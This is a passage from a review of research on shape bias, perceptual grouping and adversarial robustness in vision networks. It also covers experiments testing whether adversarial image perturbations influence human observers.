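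Among the adversarially trained networks, the three channel properties together explained 66% of the variance in robustness, but networks with wider channels were more robust, which is the opposite of what was expected. These networks were ten versions of one ResNet-50, each trained with a different perturbation size, from zero upwards, and one of them had the widest channel of all the networks compared. With only ten networks, three measures unrelated to robustness would still explain about 33% of the variance on average, so the 66% is less impressive than it sounds. The direction of the relationship is more informative, because the ten versions differ only in their adversarial training, so the training must have widened the channel.

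Subramanian and colleagues nonetheless suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust, though they leave open whether the relation is causal. Their data count against a simple version of this idea, because adversarial training raises both robustness and shape bias but moves the channel further from the human one. Channel width therefore can't explain the link between shape bias and robustness in these networks.

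The low contrast of the images may explain part of the widening. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in pixel values. When an object's own contrast is only a fifth of normal, the network may lose some of the object along with the noise and fail at noise levels that other networks tolerate. Repeating the test at full contrast, with proportionally stronger noise, would show how much the low contrast contributes.

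### Training on a simulated infancy

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, changed the training instead of comparing finished networks. Newborns see blurred images with little contrast and almost no colour, and their vision takes years to mature. The researchers collected measurements of this development from birth to 25 years and applied them to the training images, which were crude at first and close to normal later. Each pass through the data represented a month or more of life. The team tested every network on ordinary sharp images.

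The step for contrast turned out to be the most important. The program splits each image into its spatial frequencies and deletes every component with less power than

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\ 1)}.$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the image's strongest component, $t$ is the simulated age in months, and $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the strictness at birth, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly it relaxes. With $\beta = 0.0001$ and $C_t = 0$, the newborn network loses every component with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power.

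On 1.5 million photographs, a normally trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34. The version that prioritized shape reached 0.90, within the human range. A milder version reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the normal network (65.0% against 63.0%). Shuffling the order of the simulated ages produced a weaker shape bias.

Lu and colleagues then attacked a version that balanced shape bias and accuracy. FGSM and FGM both take a single step along the gradient, but FGSM limits the change to each value, while FGM limits the overall size of the perturbation. The figures are for the strongest setting of each attack.

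| Attack | Normal training | Simulated development |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 17% | 40% |
| FGM | 13% | 32% |
| PGD | 11% | 39% |

These are large gains for a method that doesn't train the network on perturbed images. But all three attacks depend on gradients, and the study's "black-box attacks" are random noise, which isn't optimized to fool the network and so can't reveal gradient masking. Nothing in the design makes masking likely, since the finished network contains no noise or rounding, but the full AutoAttack would still be a better test.

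Lu and colleagues also call their method a competitive alternative to adversarial training. They base this mostly on their network's better performance on random noise and ordinary corruptions, and on its 4.6 times lower computing time. The adversarially trained networks did well against the FGSM and FGM attacks.

The best evidence that the method works by improving grouping comes from a test with abstract shapes hidden in scenes, where the arrangement of ordinary scenery forms the outline of something else. The most shape-biased version named the hidden shape in 36.2% of images, compared with 8.7% for a normal ResNet-50, 14.3% for one trained on stylised images and 15.2% for GPT-4o. People have to group separate parts of the scene to see such a shape, but a network trained on blurred images may not. Strong blur merges the parts into one blob before any grouping takes place, and the network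 may respond to that blob directly.

When the researchers applied the three aspects of development separately, contrast alone raised shape bias to 0.73, while blur alone reached only 0.41. Contrast was also the main source of robustness. This supports the idea that shape bias and robustness share a cause that has little to do with grouping. According to Lu and colleagues, the strong components of an image mostly carry the overall structure of objects, and the weak ones mostly carry texture. Deleting the weak components therefore pushes the network towards shape, and probably also removes many of the faint predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. One change to the training images could therefore produce both shape bias and robustness without either causing the other.

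Measuring contour integration or the configural effect in the contrast-only and blur-only networks would help test whether grouping contributes to robustness. If grouping increased only where robustness did, it would remain a possible cause. If both networks grouped equally well, grouping could hardly explain the difference in their robustness.

### Grouping in adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training could itself produce grouping, because a network that can't rely on faint local patterns may have to combine evidence from distant parts of the object. The clearest evidence so far is against this, since stronger adversarial training did not improve scores on Doshi and colleagues' anagram test.

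That test doesn't isolate closure or good continuation. The ten versions of ResNet-50 in Subramanian and colleagues' study share an architecture and differ only in how strongly the training images were perturbed, so running Kim's closure measure and the hidden-path task on all ten would show whether grouping increases with robustness.

The evidence in favour comes mainly from Tahereh Toosi and Kenneth Miller at Columbia University. Toosi and Miller (2024), in *Generative perceptual inference in deep neural network models of object recognition*, took an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and gave it a Kanizsa square without any further training. Training normally passes an error backwards through the network to adjust the weights. Toosi and Miller used the same backward pass to adjust the activations of an early layer and kept the weights fixed:

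$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\, e_t,$$

where $x_t$ holds the activations at step $t$, $e_t$ is the rescaled error that reaches that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The error can measure how far the output is from a chosen label, or how far the activations have moved from the network's original response to the image.

After 20 to 40 steps, edge-like patterns appeared around the area where people see the white square. Given Rubin's drawing, the same network developed a vase-like pattern, while a network of the same design trained on faces developed a face-like one.

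Toosi and Miller show these results as example pictures, with no measurements. They don't compare the adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, so the pictures can't show that adversarial training made the difference. The pictures also don't include disks that face outwards, the control that Pang and colleagues used.

The later *Unifying Gestalt Principles Through Inference-Time Prior Integration* applies the same method more widely and reports grouping by similarity and continuation, figure-ground segregation and illusory contours. Networks trained on objects produced the Kanizsa illusion, but networks trained only on faces or only on scenes did not. If the face and scene networks also had adversarial training, as the face network in the 2024 study did, adversarial training isn't enough by itself to produce the illusion. *Human Hallucination Prediction*, an online demonstration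 of the method, makes the broader claim that robust models develop human-like perceptual biases.

### What the gradient steps reveal

In *Illusions as features*, Toosi and Miller explain why a classifier should be able to fill in a figure at all. They argue that the error it passes backwards approximates the gradient of $\log p(x \mid y)$, where $p(x \mid y)$ is the probability of image $x$ among images with label $y$. Following this gradient would make the image more typical of its class. The exact relation follows from Bayes' rule:

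$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

A perfect classifier gives the left side. The left side matches the gradient Toosi and Miller want only if the last term, which concerns what is typical of images in general, is small or points in a similar direction. *Generative inference unifies feedback processing for learning and perception* states the claim more carefully, as an approximation under certain assumptions.

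A real classifier can also have nearly correct outputs but useless gradients. For example, the function $x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, but its slope varies between 0 and 2. Ordinary training does little to remove such ripples because it only penalizes errors at the training images. Adversarial training also penalizes errors near each image, which tends to smooth the ripples out.

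This probably explains a well-known property of adversarially trained networks, called *perceptually aligned gradients*. If you change an image step by step to raise the score of another label, the changes look like static with an ordinary network, but with an adversarially trained one they look like features that people recognise as belonging to the new class. The edges in the Kanizsa square may be another example. If so, they would show that the network's gradient reflects what objects look like, though the forward pass that chooses the label might not group the disks at all.

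Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested whether such gradients can also cause robustness. They trained classifiers on unperturbed images only and added a penalty for gradients that point the wrong way:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda \sum_{c}\big(1 - \cos(\nabla_x f_c(x),\, g_c(x))\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual classification loss, $f_c$ is the score for class $c$, and $g_c(x)$ is a direction along which moving the image should make it look more like that class. In the simplest version, $g_c(x)$ points from the image towards an example of class $c$ or the class average, and in another, a diffusion model provides it. The resulting networks were about as robust as adversarially trained ones. Adding the penalty to two standard forms of adversarial training improved robustness by up to 2.24% and 5.25%, respectively.

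Aligned gradients can make a network harder to fool and can make illusory edges appear when someone runs it backwards, so they are a plausible common cause of both. Neither effect requires the classifier to treat the disks as one unit.

Illusory contours also appear in networks not trained for robustness. Kobayashi and Nishida (2026), in *Visualizing Illusory Contours Perceived by Deep Neural Networks*, searched for an image that produced the same early-layer activations as an illusory figure, while constraining the pixels of the inducing shapes. Illusory shapes appeared for several convolutional networks trained on object recognition, but not for untrained networks or control images. These controls make the evidence more convincing than the Kanizsa pictures from the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

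Masked-image networks are the best example of completion without adversarial training. Li and colleagues hid one dot in a symmetrical pattern and moved its visible partner by 6 or 12 pixels. The dot that the network filled in moved too, although nothing near the gap had changed, and it became fainter when the researchers disrupted the rest of the symmetry. This dependence on distant parts of the image is closer to grouping than completing an edge between two nearby disks is. It doesn't seem to make networks robust, since Li, Wang and colleagues found almost no robustness in the networks they tested that had learned without labels.

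## Whether adversarial images affect people

The idea that grouping might protect a classifier depends on people not being fooled by adversarial perturbations. Until 2018 this was mostly an assumption. Experiments since then have found that perturbations influence people, usually slightly, but sometimes strongly when the perturbation is large and comes from certain kinds of network.

### Very brief presentations

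An attacker can't compute a gradient through a human brain, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations on networks and tested whether they transferred to people, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They optimised each perturbation against ten convolutional networks at once, because one that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They also gave some of the networks an initial layer that blurs the image more towards its edges, as the eye does. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32/255, enough for people to notice.

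The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that interrupts further processing. They chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog" or "spider" and "snake". As a control, some pictures had their perturbation added upside down. Flipping the perturbation keeps its strength but breaks its relation to the picture, and the flipped version changed the test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

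Most participants made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which seems to reanalyse the same data, reports an average increase of between 4 and 9 percentage points over the control.

In another condition, neither label was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of labels, they chose the target label more than half the time. Damage to the picture alone wouldn't push answers towards a particular label.

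With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that lateral and feedback connections may protect people, and several theories of grouping rely on the same connections. But they note that people with more time may be just as vulnerable to different perturbations, ones that nobody can compute from a feedforward network. Many of the perturbations they used seemed to break up the edges of objects or create new texture boundaries. These changes could interfere with grouping, but they did not test whether this happened.

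### Guessing the machine's answer

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) tested whether people can tell which label a network gave an image. Many of the images were patterns computed from scratch, such as a golden blob that a network labelled "bagel". In the first experiment, participants picked the network's label over a random one 74% of the time. When participants chose from 48 labels, 88% of them picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.

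That last figure is a percentage of participants, not of answers. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated that blindfolded participants would have scored about 45% on the same measure. The average participant matched the network on 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on at least half.

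The researchers then showed people ten of these images with four possible labels each. When the three wrong labels were random, people matched the network 49.8% of the time. When they chose wrong labels that shared visible features with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For a glowing orange curve that the network called "volcano", the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People had apparently matched the network more often with random labels by ruling out unsuitable ones, whereas the network was over 99% confident when choosing among all 1,000 labels. With images that looked like television static, agreement was at chance.

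Even if people had agreed strongly with the model's labels, that wouldn't have meant the images fooled them. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. They also doubt that people could guess the model's label when an attacker has spread tiny changes over a whole photograph.

One of their experiments suggests a role for grouping. It used photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, including one of a subway train that the network labeled a milk can. People guessed the network's label well above chance, perhaps because some patches looked like miniature versions of the object in that label. Someone who sees the patch and the train as separate things can guess "milk can" and still know that the picture shows a train. But the experiment did not test whether this separation keeps people from making the network's mistake.

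### Small biases with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two perturbed versions of the same photograph and let them look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, with 389 participants, each version was perturbed towards a different wrong label, such as "cat" or "truck". Participants were asked which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. Someone who always picked the sharper image couldn't give the predicted answer to both questions.

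With perturbations of at most 2/255, people chose the version predicted by the networks 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations. The human bias grew with the size of the perturbation, but even at 16/255, people made few errors when classifying a single perturbed image.

In a further experiment, people had to choose which of two perturbed images looked more like the target. One perturbation was made with a transformer and the other with a convolutional network, and people chose the transformer's version more often. The transformer's perturbations contained stronger edges, which tended to follow edges already in the photograph. Across images, people's preference for the transformer's version rose slightly with the difference in edge strength (a correlation of 0.16).

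Perturbations that follow contours seem, if anything, to influence people more. This counts somewhat against the argument that perturbations are ragged and that grouping by good continuation filters them out. However, the correlation is weak, and units that detect each edge separately could also produce it.

### Perturbations made with robust networks

All these effects are small, but Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) reported a much larger one in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They computed perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on adversarially trained versions of it. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no interrupting pattern, and chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

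The researchers limited the perturbation's length, $\|\delta\|_2$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. At a limit of 30, perturbations from the best adversarially trained network changed about 90% of people's answers. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, whereas extra time seemed to protect people in the experiment with brief presentations.

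A length of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, but large for an adversarial perturbation. It corresponds to a typical change of $30/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.077$, or about 20/255, in each of the image's 150,528 colour values. That is enough to draw faint features of another animal. People presumably have to group these features to see the new animal, in which case grouping would help the attack.

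Smaller perturbations can have a similar effect. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks within 8/255 that led both the model and people to identify a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens, but they cast doubt on the common assumption that changes of this size never alter what people see.

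Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks see much as people do, as the results with such networks might suggest. They used 1,008 artificial images on which two adversarially trained networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' labels. On images designed to make it disagree with another network, each of four networks matched individual participants' answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other participants matched individual answers at least 85% of the time.

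The four networks' average had to be close to 50%, because each answer had to agree with one network and disagree with the other. A single network could still have scored much higher, but none did. Better evidence that robust networks differ from people comes from 17 others that the researchers had not used to make the images. On average, these networks matched a participant's answers 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for another participant. So a robust network can be used to find changes that affect people even if its boundaries between categories are quite different from theirs.

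### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that nobody has found a true adversarial example for people. They apply the definition used for networks. If $h$ is a person's classification, $x$ a photograph of bananas and $t$ any label chosen in advance, the attacker needs a change $\delta$ such that

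$$h(x)=\text{banana}, \qquad h(x+\delta)=t, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.01.$$

A standard ResNet-50 labels the bananas a crocodile after a change this small. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no such change would make a person do so. To refute them, an experiment would have to let people look directly at the image for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". None of the experiments above comes close to meeting that standard:

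| Test | Change per colour value | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | up to 32/255 | 63 or 71 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors than the control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest change | up to 2/255 | unlimited | 52% choose the predicted version (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | typically about 20/255 | 200 ms | about 90% of answers change |
| Crocodile conjecture | up to about 2.6/255 | at least 100 to 200 ms | predicted not to see a crocodile |

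Wichmann and Geirhos also object that the brief presentations made even the unperturbed pictures hard to classify, with about 75% correct where guessing would give 50%, and that the labels were similar to each other. A small change to the image can easily alter an uncertain choice between a cat and a dog. They exclude ambiguous images for the same reason, since any classifier with more than one label has images near the boundary between two labels, where a tiny change is enough to switch the label. Networks are unusual because an attacker can start from almost any clear photograph and get almost any label.

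The opposing side focuses more on the sensitivities that people and networks share. Elsayed and colleagues call their images a new class of illusions, and Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Their experiments support this conclusion, but it is compatible with the crocodile conjecture, because a perturbation can bias people's choice between two versions of an omelette image without making anyone see a cat.

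Part of the dispute is about who decides what an image shows. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, describe an adversarial example as an image on which a model disagrees with some standard of truth. If human judgement is the standard and people agree with the model, the attack has failed and the image is an example of the new category, so no image could count as fooling people. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this by comparing the judgements of people who see an image for a fraction of a second with those of people who can look for as long as they like. This works less well for Gaziv and colleagues' images, because if people still see the new animal after a long look, one can reasonably say that what the picture shows has changed.

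### An illusion caused by grouping

Wichmann and Geirhos also exclude visual illusions, including the Kanizsa triangle. People see edges in the figure that aren't there, but it isn't a slightly altered version of an image that they had seen correctly. The illusion also depends on a particular arrangement of shapes, and it can't be added to an arbitrary photograph to produce a chosen label.

The sheet of paper in Gilchrist's doorway is a harder case. People correctly saw it as white without the notches, but with them it looked almost black, so a small change caused a large error through grouping by plane. Wichmann and Geirhos's definition allows several measures of a change's size, including the number of changed pixels, by which the notches might well count as small. It also doesn't require anyone to compute the change from a gradient.

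The paper still isn't an adversarial example in their sense, because the method isn't general. It needs two differently lit rooms and a carefully chosen viewpoint, and it changes how light a surface looks without changing what the object is. Requiring a general method is sensible, since networks' errors are so troubling because arbitrary images are easy to attack. Illusions are still relevant to grouping, though. The doorway shows that grouping can mislead people as well as help them, much as the argument about attacks through context predicts for networks.

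### Whether grouping is what protects people

None of these experiments disrupted grouping in people and then measured how strongly perturbations affected them. The experiments that showed images only briefly come closest, because linking the fragments of a curved contour seems to take longer than 70 milliseconds. But brief presentation also leaves less time for every other process that might correct an error.

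Zhou and Firestone suggest another possible explanation, that the eye can't resolve some perturbations. This can't be the full explanation, since Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, even at a size where those from a robust network changed most of their answers. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that people also have richer visual experience than networks, use vision for many tasks, and represent scenes in three dimensions as separate objects. Only this last explanation directly involves grouping.

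Wichmann and Geirhos attribute human robustness to shape, because a tiny perturbation can't significantly change an object's outline. Dujmović and colleagues expect that networks would resist these attacks if they relied on the features people use, including shape, the relations between parts, and Gestalt principles. Neither paper tests grouping separately from the other features. A system could also recognise whole outlines by matching them to stored templates, without grouping their fragments first.

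A direct test could use Lonnqvist and colleagues' segmented objects, with the segments either aligned with the outline or turned away from it. Researchers would compute perturbations for both versions and check that they affected a set of test networks equally. If $B$ is the share of answers that match the label a perturbation favours, the effect of disrupting grouping is

$$D = (B_{\text{adv}} - B_{\text{flip}})_{\text{turned}} - (B_{\text{adv}} - B_{\text{flip}})_{\text{aligned}},$$

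where "flip" means the same perturbation upside down. A positive $D$ would not be enough, because turning the segments also makes the object harder to recognise, and people are easier to influence when they are unsure. The experiment would therefore need a third version, with aligned segments at a contrast low enough to cause as many errors as the turned ones do before anyone adds a perturbation. If grouping protects people, perturbations should influence them more with the turned segments than with the faint ones.
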